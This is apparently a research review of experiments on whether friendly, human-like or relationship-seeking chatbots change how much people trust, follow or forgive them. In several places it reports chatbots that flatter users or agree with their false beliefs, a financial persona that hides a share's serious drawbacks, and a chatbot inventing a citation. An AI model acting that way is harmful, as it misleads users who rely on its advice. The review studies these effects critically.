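Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment on financial advice as evidence that people trust a friendly chatbot more even when its guidance is worse. In the experiment, reported in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 31 participants played investors with given preferences, such as steady income. Each participant used two versions of a chatbot, one extroverted and agreeable and the other conscientious and reserved. They discussed four shares with each version and then ranked them, and the researchers compared their rankings with a financial expert's.

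Participants' rankings correlated less with the expert's when they used the extroverted adviser (0.12 on average) than when they used the other version (0.26). Takayanagi and colleagues do not report whether this difference is statistically significant. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale, p = .005), but overall their emotional trust in it was not significantly higher (5.15 against 5.04, p = .600). Emotional trust differed only among participants whose preferences both versions had understood reasonably well.

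The two advisers also gave different advice. The extroverted one emphasized a share's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the other gave a more balanced account, so even a critical reader would have learned less from the extroverted adviser. The experiment shows that a persona can change the advice as well as the tone, but it doesn't show that people examined the extroverted adviser's claims less carefully.

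People may struggle to judge such advice even when the advisers' personas don't differ. In a companion experiment with 29 participants, the same team compared an adviser that knew the investor's preferences with one that didn't. Participants' rankings were closer to the expert's with the informed adviser (0.31 against 0.11), but they rated the two advisers about equally on six of seven measures, including both kinds of trust.

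Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, kept the chatbot's recommendation the same distance from the participant's view and varied its style. The 108 participants judged four moral dilemmas, such as whether a junior accountant should report her boss for misstating the accounts. They marked a position on a scale from 0 to 100, and the chatbot then recommended a position usually 15 to 20 points away. After discussing it, participants could revise their judgement. Oleksa measured the weight of advice (*WOA*):

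*WOA* = (*D*₂ − *D*₁) / (*A* − *D*₁)

Here *D*₁ is the first judgement, *A* the advice and *D*₂ the revised judgement. Someone who starts at 40, hears 60 and moves to 45 gives the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

The average weight people gave the advice was 0.26 with a caring chatbot, 0.19 with an impersonal one, and 0.14 with a third version that spoke of what "we" should consider. These differences were not significant (p = .254). The 95% interval for the difference between the caring and impersonal versions was roughly −0.08 to 0.21, so warmth could have reduced the weight of advice somewhat or doubled it. People talked more with the caring chatbot, typically over three turns instead of one, but those who talked more did not follow the advice more.

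Oleksa also found that among people who were less sure of their first judgement, the caring chatbot's advice carried more weight than the impersonal one's (0.28 against 0.11, p = .031). This fits Yazan and colleagues' idea that warmth matters most when people are unsure. But it was one of about sixteen such comparisons, and if warmth had no effect, sixteen independent comparisons would produce at least one result this strong about 40% of the time. Oleksa presents it as a hypothesis for a larger study. Because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, a person who follows the advice isn't necessarily making a mistake.

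### Being nice and agreeing are different

A chatbot's tone can be warm or neutral whether or not it agrees with the user. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied tone and agreement separately. Its 224 participants each spent about six minutes discussing driverless cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and it either came to agree with the participant or kept presenting both sides.

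The study's closest measure of scrutiny was a scale of reactance, the urge to push back against influence. Participants reported how irritated they felt and whether they had been "looking for flaws" in the chatbot's responses. The chatbot's tone had no significant effect on reactance (p = .115). Participants showed less reactance when the chatbot came to agree with them (2.09 against 2.75, p = .004), but people have little reason to push back against something that agrees with them. Participants' attitudes to driverless cars did not change significantly overall.

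Praise combined with agreement made some people suspicious. Among the complimentary chatbots, participants rated the one that adopted their opinion as less authentic than the one that kept presenting both sides (3.55 against 4.03). When the chatbots were neutral, the one that adopted the participant's opinion was rated more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). A participant who had talked to the flattering, agreeable version compared it to a "yes man" whom people "tend not to take … seriously". Agreement from a neutral chatbot could seem like an honest assessment, and one participant thought it had agreed because he was making good points.

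People can also lose confidence in a model that agrees with them when they are wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 participants, one group used a model that went along with users' beliefs even when they were false. That group relied on the model 58% of the time, and their stated trust in it fell during the task, while trust rose in the comparison group. Neither this experiment nor Sun and Wang's gives much reason to expect a more agreeable chatbot to be more convincing.

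A chatbot that people trust less can influence them more. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that opposed their views, supported them or stayed balanced. People tended to trust the opposing chatbot less, but they were more likely to change their opinions after talking to it. So a survey showing that users trust a friendly chatbot more would not show that they are more likely to follow its recommendations.

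But an adviser that never gives way can provoke resistance. When Oleksa tried out the dilemmas on twelve people, the chatbot held its position whatever they wrote, and in about 27% of trials participants ended up further from its recommendation than they started. One wrote, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too". For the main experiment, Oleksa let the chatbot concede up to five points if the participant raised a new consideration.

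### How friendly was the friendly chatbot?

Three of these experiments asked participants to rate the chatbot's manner. The ratings help explain the mixed results.

| Experiment | Neutral version (out of 7) | Friendly version (out of 7) | Effect of friendliness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yazan and colleagues | 4.78 | 5.66 | More agreement with wrong answers; no clear effect on checking |
| Sun and Wang | 4.81 | 4.97 | No clear effect on reactance |
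| Oleksa | 4.37 | 4.04 | No clear effect on the weight of advice |

The studies used different questions to get these ratings, so the ratings are comparable only within each row. Only Yazan and colleagues' participants saw a sizeable difference in warmth. In Sun and Wang's main experiment, the difference was statistically significant but tiny, though it had been larger in a pretest. Oleksa's participants rated the caring chatbot slightly colder than the impersonal one, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The null results in the last two rows therefore provide little evidence about what happens when people do find a chatbot warmer.

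All three neutral versions scored above the midpoint of 4, including one that Oleksa had instructed never to say "you" or mention an emotion. Modern chatbots are polite and helpful by default, and people may perceive that as warmth. Sun and Wang left out a hostile version because commercial chatbots are not hostile. These experiments therefore test the effect of making an already pleasant chatbot friendlier. Making a curt chatbot pleasant might have a larger effect.

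Formal language and a human voice can also make people more likely to accept advice. Oleksa describes an experiment by Hashemi in which people accepted advice more readily when it came in formal language, which they found more polite. In another experiment, by Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers, people taking a general-knowledge quiz followed an assistant's nudges more often when it spoke in a human voice than when it used text. A text chatbot with emojis may therefore have a weaker effect than the chatbots people worry about.

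The experiments were also short. Participants took about 20 minutes on average in Yazan and colleagues' study and about an hour in Takayanagi and colleagues'. That is long enough for a halo effect but not for a lasting bond, and a deeper truth bias and weaker counterarguing may depend on such a bond. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot for months may check its answers less than these participants did, or may have learned which answers to doubt.

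### Seeming able and seeming to feel

People may follow a chatbot because it seems competent, whether or not they think it has feelings. In *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked people what mental capacities they thought a language model had, then let them revise their decisions after seeing its advice. People who thought the model was more intelligent took its advice more often. People who thought it had more capacity for experience, such as emotions, did not, and if anything took its advice less. The researchers measured these beliefs without changing them, so other differences between people could explain the pattern.

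Still, Colombatto and colleagues' result fits poorly with the idea that people defer to a chatbot because they see it as a feeling companion. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports that how a model is introduced changes what mental abilities people think it has. If calling a chatbot a companion makes it seem more emotional but no more intelligent, the Colombatto result gives no reason to expect people to follow its advice more.

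Style and signs of expertise also seem to affect different judgements. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), an experiment with 285 American adults, the style of financial advice was associated with how people judged the message and its safety, while labelling the source an expert was most clearly associated with how knowledgeable they thought it was. Trust was the strongest correlate of intended reliance, but Song and colleagues' results show why stated intentions can mislead.

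Asking people to bid money for a tool's help is a stricter way to measure reliance. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults a diagram-drawing tool that failed on one, three or five of ten tasks. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on further tasks, with a reward of $0.50 each time it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The study did not vary the tool's manner, but the same method could test whether people overbid for a friendly one. These participants saw each failure before bidding, whereas Yazan and colleagues' participants had to find the chatbot's errors themselves.

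## When a friendly chatbot is caught in an error, do people forgive it?

Some researchers have studied how people react to a chatbot's error by making the error impossible to miss. People who notice it might excuse the mistake, go on liking the chatbot, or go on relying on its answers, and any of these could look like forgiveness. For example, a host whose chatbot was wrong about couscous could excuse the mistake but read every food packet from then on instead of relying on the chatbot.

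### Drew and the spinach

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people online to talk to Drew, a social chatbot (one built for conversation and company). The conversation took about 15 minutes and had four stages:

1. Drew made small talk. It asked people about their day and their favourite dish, and told them that it liked Italian food best.
2. The conversation turned to health, and Drew made a false claim. Sen and Lee used two common misconceptions: that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, and that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed the claim.
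3. Drew made more small talk.
4. Participants received a correction from Drew itself, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage, depending on the group to which Sen and Lee had randomly assigned them.

Participants then rated their belief in the claim again, and rated Drew. All the scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Source of the correction | Average fall in belief | Trust in Drew | Drew's expertise |
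| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The corrections reduced belief by similar amounts (p = .638), though the groups were too small to show that all three work equally well. The 95% interval for the difference between Drew and the webpage runs from about 0.6 points in the webpage's favour to almost one point in Drew's. The differences in trust and expertise between the self-correcting Drew and the other two groups were statistically significant.

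Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixes the mistaken belief without damaging the chatbot's credibility. But participants rated their trust only once, at the end, and the study had no comparison group in which Drew made no error and none in which the error went uncorrected. Self-correction may have preserved trust, raised it, or just limited the loss.

Correcting itself also gave Drew a chance to show some knowledge, because it presented the evidence against its own claim. In the other groups, that evidence came from Dr. Kerry or the webpage. Participants who met Dr. Kerry rated Dr. Kerry's expertise at 5.59, almost the same as the self-correcting Drew's 5.52. People may have given credit to whichever chatbot explained the facts, whether or not it had admitted a mistake.

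Participants often mentioned honesty. One wrote that checking and correcting his own statements made Drew "appear more honest". Another inferred that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". The researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so Drew hadn't learned anything. If people conclude from such a correction that a chatbot catches its own mistakes, they may see less reason to look for others. Sen and Lee didn't measure whether participants checked later answers less.

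### Liking someone more for a mistake

One participant in the self-correction group thought that "misinformation on a small scale makes the bot feel more real". This resembles what psychologists call the pratfall effect. In 1966 Elliot Aronson, Ben Willerman and Joanne Floyd played students a recording of a man answering quiz questions. If the man got nearly everything right, students liked him more when he then spilled coffee on himself, but if he did only moderately well, the spill made them like him less. Sen and Lee cite a 2024 experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues that extends the idea to chat agents. People saw agents that corrected their own errors as more human-like and more capable than agents that made no errors.

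Spilling coffee is unrelated to how well someone answers quiz questions. Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, describe an earlier study in which people found a faulty robot more likeable than a flawless one, and no less intelligent, when its errors were likewise unrelated to the task. In several other studies they review, people trusted faulty robots less. A chatbot that tells a host to serve wheat to a guest with coeliac disease has failed at its task, so there is less reason to expect people to find the mistake endearing.

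### When friendliness looks like a cover

Some of the people who learned of Drew's error from another source reconsidered its friendliness. One described a halo effect, saying that Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant". A participant in the Dr. Kerry group felt that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

Sen and Lee suggest that an error does more damage to a chatbot's standing with a user when the chatbot has built a stronger connection with them. These comments fit that idea, but testing it would require comparing a friendly Drew with an unfriendly one.

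The comments also weren't typical. Participants' average ratings of how pleasant Drew was to be with did not differ significantly: 6.07 in the Dr. Kerry group, 6.18 in the webpage group and 6.25 in the self-correction group. They apparently gave these ratings in the closing questionnaire, after the correction. If so, people who trusted Drew less liked it about as much as the others did.

People could like Drew and still rate it lower, which is an encouraging sign that fondness doesn't protect a chatbot from criticism. But they had known Drew for 15 minutes and had seen it make one error, about spinach or sleep. Someone who has had a parasocial relationship with a chatbot for several months has more good experiences to weigh against a mistake, but also more reason to feel betrayed by it.

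### Does rapport make a correction work better?

Sen and Lee also argue that a social connection with a chatbot makes a correction more effective, provided the correction comes from that chatbot. In the self-correction group, people who reported disclosing more about themselves to Drew changed their belief more (r = .38, p = .028). The correlation was −.12 in the Dr. Kerry group and −.02 in the webpage group.

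Every participant made small talk with Drew, the chatbot, so the experiment didn't vary rapport. It compared people who responded differently to the same friendly chatbot, which leaves other explanations open. If participants rated their connection to Drew after the correction, being persuaded by it may have made them feel closer to it. That would also explain why the correlation appeared only when Drew did the correcting.

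Another possibility is that people who liked Drew believed its false claim more strongly in the first place. Across all the groups, stronger initial belief went with a larger change (r = .50), since people who believed more had more room to lower their belief. Fond users could therefore show a larger correction because they had been more misled. This explanation would predict a similar correlation between liking and correction in all three groups, so it probably isn't the full explanation, but Sen and Lee don't report whether the correlation survives an adjustment for initial belief.

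The difference between the groups is also uncertain. Sen and Lee report that the correlation was significantly stronger in the self-correction group than in the Dr. Kerry group (p = .045), but the same test against the webpage group gives a p-value of about .09.

Sen and Lee's largest number, an *R*² of .825, needs the most caution. It comes from a regression on four ratings of Drew and the conversation in the self-correction group, and would normally mean that the ratings explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change. A correlation of .38 accounts for only about 15%. Several ratings together can explain more than one alone, but this is a very large gap for a small group. Sen and Lee recruited 40 people per group, but the degrees of freedom in their tests imply that they analysed 102 of the 120, and their p-values imply 33 in this group. They describe no exclusions in their method.

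The reported figures fit a regression without an intercept, the constant term that such a model normally includes. Without one, statistical software often measures variation from zero instead of from the average. Belief fell by 2.79 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.63, so most of the "variation" from zero is just the fact that the correction worked:

- **Total variation from zero:** 33 × 2.79² + 32 × 1.63² ≈ 342.
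- **Variation the model leaves unexplained:** 17.5% of 342 ≈ 60.
- **Variation around the average:** 32 × 1.63² ≈ 85.
- **Share of that variation explained:** 1 − 60/85 ≈ 30%.

If this is what happened, the ratings explain about 30% of the differences between people, which is much more consistent with a correlation of .38. Four random predictors would explain about 12% on average in a group of 33.

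So the hypothesis that rapport makes corrections more effective is reasonable but weakly supported. Researchers could test it by giving some participants the same error and the same correction without any small talk.

### Human-like chatbots and failed service

Marketing researchers have studied a related question for longer, because companies want to know whether giving a customer service chatbot a name and a face helps when it fails. Their experiments mostly vary human-likeness, which is not the same as warmth, and their results conflict.

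In some studies, human-likeness makes people more lenient. *When chatbots make errors* (2024) reports that people forgave more human-like chatbots more readily. They found the errors less serious and less unpleasant, and were more inclined to think they were at fault themselves. *Chatbots’ effectiveness in service recovery* describes two scenario studies, with 586 and 508 British consumers, in which human-likeness was associated with seeing a chatbot as benevolent and honest, and these impressions were associated with greater forgiveness of the company.

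In *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues measured brand avoidance, the wish to stay away from a business. They showed people pictures of a chat in which an agent failed to book a restaurant table. On a seven-point scale, avoidance averaged 5.31 when the agent was a human, 5.62 for a human-like chatbot and 5.95 for a plain one. In a later experiment, 176 hospital patients saw a chatbot fail to book a doctor's appointment. Avoidance averaged 3.46 for the human-like chatbot and 4.66 for the plain one.

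The hospital experiment also varied conversational style, which is closer to warmth. The sociable version used phrases such as "Okay, Dear", while the other kept to the task.

| Average brand avoidance | Task-focused style | Sociable style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain chatbot | 3.87 | 5.27 |
| Human-like chatbot | 3.58 | 3.34 |

Kuanr and colleagues recommend pairing human-like chatbots with a sociable style. But judging by these averages, the sociable style helped the human-like chatbot only a little, and most of the pattern comes from how badly people reacted to that style in the plain one. The restaurant version of this experiment shows a weaker pattern in the same direction. People may mind a machine's failure to book an appointment much more when it calls them "Dear" while failing.

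Two other studies found that making a chatbot human-like can lower customers' opinion of its provider. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, in *Blame the Bot* (2022), analysed 461,689 chats with a phone company's chatbot, which had a woman's name, a cartoon face and a list of likes and dislikes. They took use of the name as a sign that a customer was treating the chatbot like a person. Among angry customers, those who used the name more were less satisfied. This is weak evidence on its own, because people also use names when telling someone off, and only 7.5% of the chats had a satisfaction rating.

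However, an experiment that varied both anger and human-likeness gave the same result. Further experiments suggested that this was because people expected more of a human-like chatbot and were more disappointed by it, as expectancy violation theory predicts. The penalty disappeared when the chatbot solved the problem or when the researchers lowered people's expectations beforehand.

Huang and Lo (2025) compared hotel staff, humanoid robots and machine-like robots in *Human vs. robot service provider agents in service failures*. The more human the provider was, the less people forgave it for process failures, in which guests get what they need but the service is poor, such as when a receptionist is rude. Human-likeness made no significant difference for outcome failures, such as getting the wrong room.

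### Mood, stakes or type of failure?

A false answer is most like a failure of outcome, because the user asked for a fact and didn't get it. Huang and Lo's result would then suggest that human-likeness doesn't affect whether users forgive a chatbot for a false answer. But Kuanr and colleagues found that human-likeness softened the reaction to a chatbot that couldn't book a table. That is also a failure of outcome, so the type of failure can't fully explain the conflicting findings.

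Differences in stakes explain some of the disagreement between studies. In the hospital experiment, some patients imagined that they needed an urgent follow-up after heart bypass surgery, and their brand avoidance was 3.04 with the human-like chatbot and 5.07 with the plain one. For minor tooth pain, the figures were 3.66 and 3.97, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Low stakes could therefore explain why some studies find no effect of human-likeness, but not why others find the opposite effect.

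The customer's mood is the most promising explanation. According to the publisher's summary of the work by Crolic and colleagues, human-likeness hurt only when customers were already angry, and those who weren't angry slightly preferred a human-like chatbot. People who read about an imaginary booking are probably fairly calm, which could explain why most of the scenario studies found leniency. Mood doesn't obviously explain Huang and Lo's result, but they studied staff and physical robots, which people may judge differently from a chatbot. None of these experiments varied mood, stakes and type of failure together.

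People are usually not angry when they ask a companion chatbot a question. If anger is what makes users less forgiving, they are likely to be lenient about a mistake. They may well become angry if the mistake does harm, such as making a guest ill, but Crolic and colleagues studied people who were angry before the chatbot had done anything, so their results don't show how users would react in that case.

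### Politeness and apologies

Kumar and colleagues tested whether people are more forgiving of a robot's mistakes when it is polite. Thirty engineering students worked with a robot arm that fetched coloured cubes, and 29 others with a wheeled robot that visited rooms in a maze. Each student used a polite and a strict version of the robot, both with and without errors. The polite versions greeted the students on a screen and let them choose what the robot did next.

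Politeness didn't make up for errors with either robot. When the robot arm worked properly, median trust was 5 out of 5 for both versions. When it made errors, median trust fell to 2.50 for the strict version and 1.25 for the polite one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .52 after correction for multiple comparisons). With the wheeled robot, median trust was 4 for both faulty versions.

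The errors weren't quite the same, though. The polite arm asked students to choose a colour and then brought a different one, while the strict arm brought the cubes in an awkward order without asking. Ignoring a request is a more blatant mistake and also rude. 43% of the students named the polite but faulty arm the least polite of the four versions, even though it greeted them with "Shalom!" and thanked them at the end.

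Chatbots usually apologise when someone points out a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a user had caught a chatbot in an error. The chatbot had got the time of a booking wrong, invented a reference to a research article, or suggested careers based on a gender stereotype. Participants chose between pairs of apologies, each followed by the same correction. A rote apology contained little more than "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave the cause of the error, and an empathic one focused on the trouble the error might have caused.

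Participants preferred explanations overall. When the error was a stereotype, however, they preferred empathy, partly because the explanation mentioned the training data, which sounded to some like an excuse. When the error was an invented reference, they had no clear preference. Participants also said they would trust the chatbot's next answer more after the booking error than after either of the others.

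People who enjoyed small talk with chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, and the odds of choosing it rose by about 15% with each extra point on a seven-point scale. That apology is less useful than the explanatory one for deciding whether to trust the next answer. After the chatbot invented a reference, it told Alice in the explanatory version that it writes from patterns in its training data without checking facts as it goes. In the empathic version, it told her something she presumably knew already, that false references waste researchers' time.

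Every version in the experiment included an apology and a successful correction, so it measured which apology people liked, not whether apologising restores trust. Evidence on whether it does is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which people responded well to robots that admitted a mistake, but also one in which participants preferred a robot that ignored its errors to one that politely acknowledged or explained them. Sen and Lee cite research on robots that failed repeatedly, in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust.

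### Forgiving an error and failing to see it

In nearly all of these experiments, the failure was obvious because a correction arrived, a booking fell through, or Alice had already noticed the problem. These experiments can show how people treat a chatbot they know is wrong, but not whether its friendliness would have kept them from noticing the error. A lenient rating from someone who knows about the mistake is therefore not evidence of overreliance.

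People can forgive a chatbot's error and still scrutinize it more closely afterwards. One of Ashktorab and colleagues' participants wrote about the invented reference, "I wouldn't be angry at the chatbot because it's one mistake", but added that they probably wouldn't use it again because they expected more mistakes. The couscous host could similarly forgive the chatbot but check its next recipe.

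Forgiveness is more worrying when it comes from misjudging what happened. Participants in *When chatbots make errors* who forgave a human-like chatbot did so partly because they blamed themselves. If the host blames a wrong answer on how she phrased her question, she learns nothing about the chatbot's reliability. She will probably word her next question more carefully and trust the answer as much as before. She also has little reason to report an error she thinks was her own.

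A study of forgiveness could separate these cases by asking users whether the answer was wrong, whose fault it was, and whether they would check the next one. A user who recognizes the error, holds the chatbot responsible and would check its next answer can fully forgive it without being any easier to mislead.

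## Do people attached to a companion chatbot defer to it?

The people Drew the chatbot misled about spinach had been talking to it for only a few minutes. Attachments that last for months are harder to study, because researchers can't assign people to form them. Instead, researchers have read users' private conversations, given people a chatbot for three or four weeks, and analysed the protests when a company withdrew a popular model. They found that some users let a chatbot make personal judgements for them, and that attached users can be loud critics. None of these studies measured whether attachment makes people more likely to accept a false statement.

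### Handing over a judgement

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The researchers left out transcripts that were purely role-play, since a character's words may not reflect what the user thinks. Three to five people read each transcript and marked the user's messages for 14 behaviours linked to "emotional overreliance", which the researchers used to mean relying on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or reduces the user's autonomy. This differs from accepting a wrong answer. The researchers didn't assess whether the chatbots' advice was correct, and much of it concerned questions with no correct answer, such as whether to leave an unfaithful spouse.

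At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of those messages. The two most common behaviours were telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a real companion, neither of which involves deferring to it. The annotators also looked for 35 kinds of harm connected with the chatbot, such as distress or dependency, and found at least one in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

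Four of their categories bear on deference and confidence:

| What the annotators marked | Times marked | Transcripts (of 114) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treating the chatbot's advice or judgement as credible | 201 | 22 |
| Giving it authority over an emotional or personal judgement | 87 | 13 |
| Losing confidence in one's own abilities or judgement | 3 | 1 |
| Losing trust in one's own memory | 2 | 2 |

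The first category is broad because it includes any request to the chatbot for personal advice. The second is closer to deference, and includes users letting the chatbot decide whether they are "overthinking" a worry about a relationship. This happened in about one transcript in nine, and in fewer than 1% of all the users' messages.

At most three transcripts contain evidence that a user lost confidence in their own judgement. The true number may be higher, because users who have stopped trusting their judgement may not notice, or may not tell the chatbot. But these transcripts give little support to the idea that companion chatbots commonly undermine people's confidence.

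The same person can defer to a chatbot and argue with it. One woman asked a character called Gackt for advice about her boyfriend. When it kept blaming how she handled emotions, she objected, in the researchers' paraphrase, "I'm not naive or unaware, and I don't need you to rescue me". Yet she gave its advice so much weight that she said she would hold it responsible if the relationship ended badly.

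Most of the transcripts probably don't record long relationships. Only 63 users' files had usable dates, and half of those covered about two and a half hours or less, although a few long histories raised the average to 92 days. The study had no comparison group of people who felt indifferent to their chatbot, so it shows that some companion users defer, but not whether they defer more than other people who ask a chatbot for advice.

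### Three or four weeks with a chatbot

Randomised trials can show how a chatbot's features affect people, as long as the researchers control the relevant feature. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

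The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use. Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, and they spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so the dependence may have caused the long conversations.

The engaging voice did not clearly make people more dependent. At the same level of daily use, people who had it were slightly less dependent than people who used text. However, they talked for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text users. Adjusting for time therefore leaves out any dependence the voice caused by keeping people talking longer. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without it.

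In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include a group without a chatbot. They assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships with family and friends. Like the ChatGPT trial, this study did not measure whether people checked or corrected what the chatbot told them.

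In a survey four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of the 65 Replika users who replied (22%) said they had continued chatting with it after the trial, and only six were still doing so. By comparison, 40 of the 65 word-game players who replied (62%) said they had continued playing. Because so few respondents kept using Replika, people with a lasting attachment to a chatbot may be quite unlike the average trial participant.

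The closest test of this question is a newer trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a language model tried to form a relationship with its user, and recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In its most relationship-seeking form, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. At the other extreme, it was cold and formal.

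The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. They trained it on thousands of pairs of answers, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, and then added a multiple of it while the model was working:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the model's activity at one layer of the network, *v* is the steering vector and *h*′ is the altered activity. Each participant's model used one of five values of λ, from −1 (most avoidant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). A written instruction could also have made the model friendly, but a participant might have overridden it by asking the model to change its manner. In simulated tests, such requests had little effect on the steered model.

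Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British politics. The table shows how each assignment changed participants' average ratings, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding | Emotional instead of political topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
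| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 | −4.3 |

The relationship-seeking versions also made people 6.0 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, so the persona did increase attachment. It had much less effect on reliance (p = .042), which depended more on the topic. An obvious explanation is that conversations about a job or a marriage produce advice people can act on that week, while debates about government policy usually don't. How much people rely on a chatbot may therefore depend more on what they ask it than on how fond they are of it.

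Participants did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.9 to 2.3 points, so even a month of daily use produced little or no halo effect on this rating. But helpfulness differs from accuracy, and nobody asked participants how often they thought the model was wrong.

The small rise in reliance is weak evidence of deference. The measure averaged agreement with two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. Someone could agree with the first without following any advice, and could agree with the second because the advice was good.

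The steering vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Participants may have acted on the model's advice more often because it endorsed what they already wanted to do.

The political conversations could have provided a better test. In those, the model argued for a policy, and participants rated their support for it before and after. Comparing the changes in support across the five versions would show whether people yield more to a model that behaves like a friend, but the trial's main results don't include this comparison.

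### What the GPT-4o protesters complained about

The protests over GPT-4o suggest that attachment to a chatbot does not make people generally uncritical. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the old model within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026.

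In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both, and more than half fitted none of Lai's categories. One user said of a companion, Rui, that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another told OpenAI, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

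Users also objected to how the company had made the change. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to appeal to users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. Some of the anger was therefore the kind that any forced update can provoke, even in users who aren't attached to the product.

Users told OpenAI that GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable for complex professional work. According to a comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions in English and Japanese, the new version "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself". These complaints show that people who miss a model can criticize its successor, but they provide little evidence about whether those people noticed or challenged the earlier model's mistakes.

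Wu's larger collection covers a wider range of complaints, including some about changes to GPT-4o while it was still available. In September 2025, for instance, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o included the value of a long-standing relationship with it and doubts that the replacement was good enough. Wu sorted the posts by theme using GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family.

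None of this shows that GPT-4o's admirers overlooked its faults. People who used the hashtag were campaigning to keep the model, so they had little reason to list its faults there, even known ones such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to reverse an update in April 2025. Many people who disliked GPT-4o's answers had no reason to join in. The 1,482 posts also came from only 381 accounts. A fairer test would compare what the same people wrote about GPT-4o's mistakes before the withdrawal with what they wrote about GPT-5's afterwards.

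Loud complaints can also be inaccurate. Protesters called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost empathy and, as its title indicates, disputes it. If it is right, users noticed a real change but misidentified it, which can easily happen when people judge a model by how its replies make them feel.

Replika's users had reacted similarly in 2023, when its maker removed erotic role-play. Lai summarizes a case study by Ciriello and colleagues in which users likened the change to their companion's death and accused the company of betraying them. They were objecting to the change in their companion rather than to anything false it had told them.

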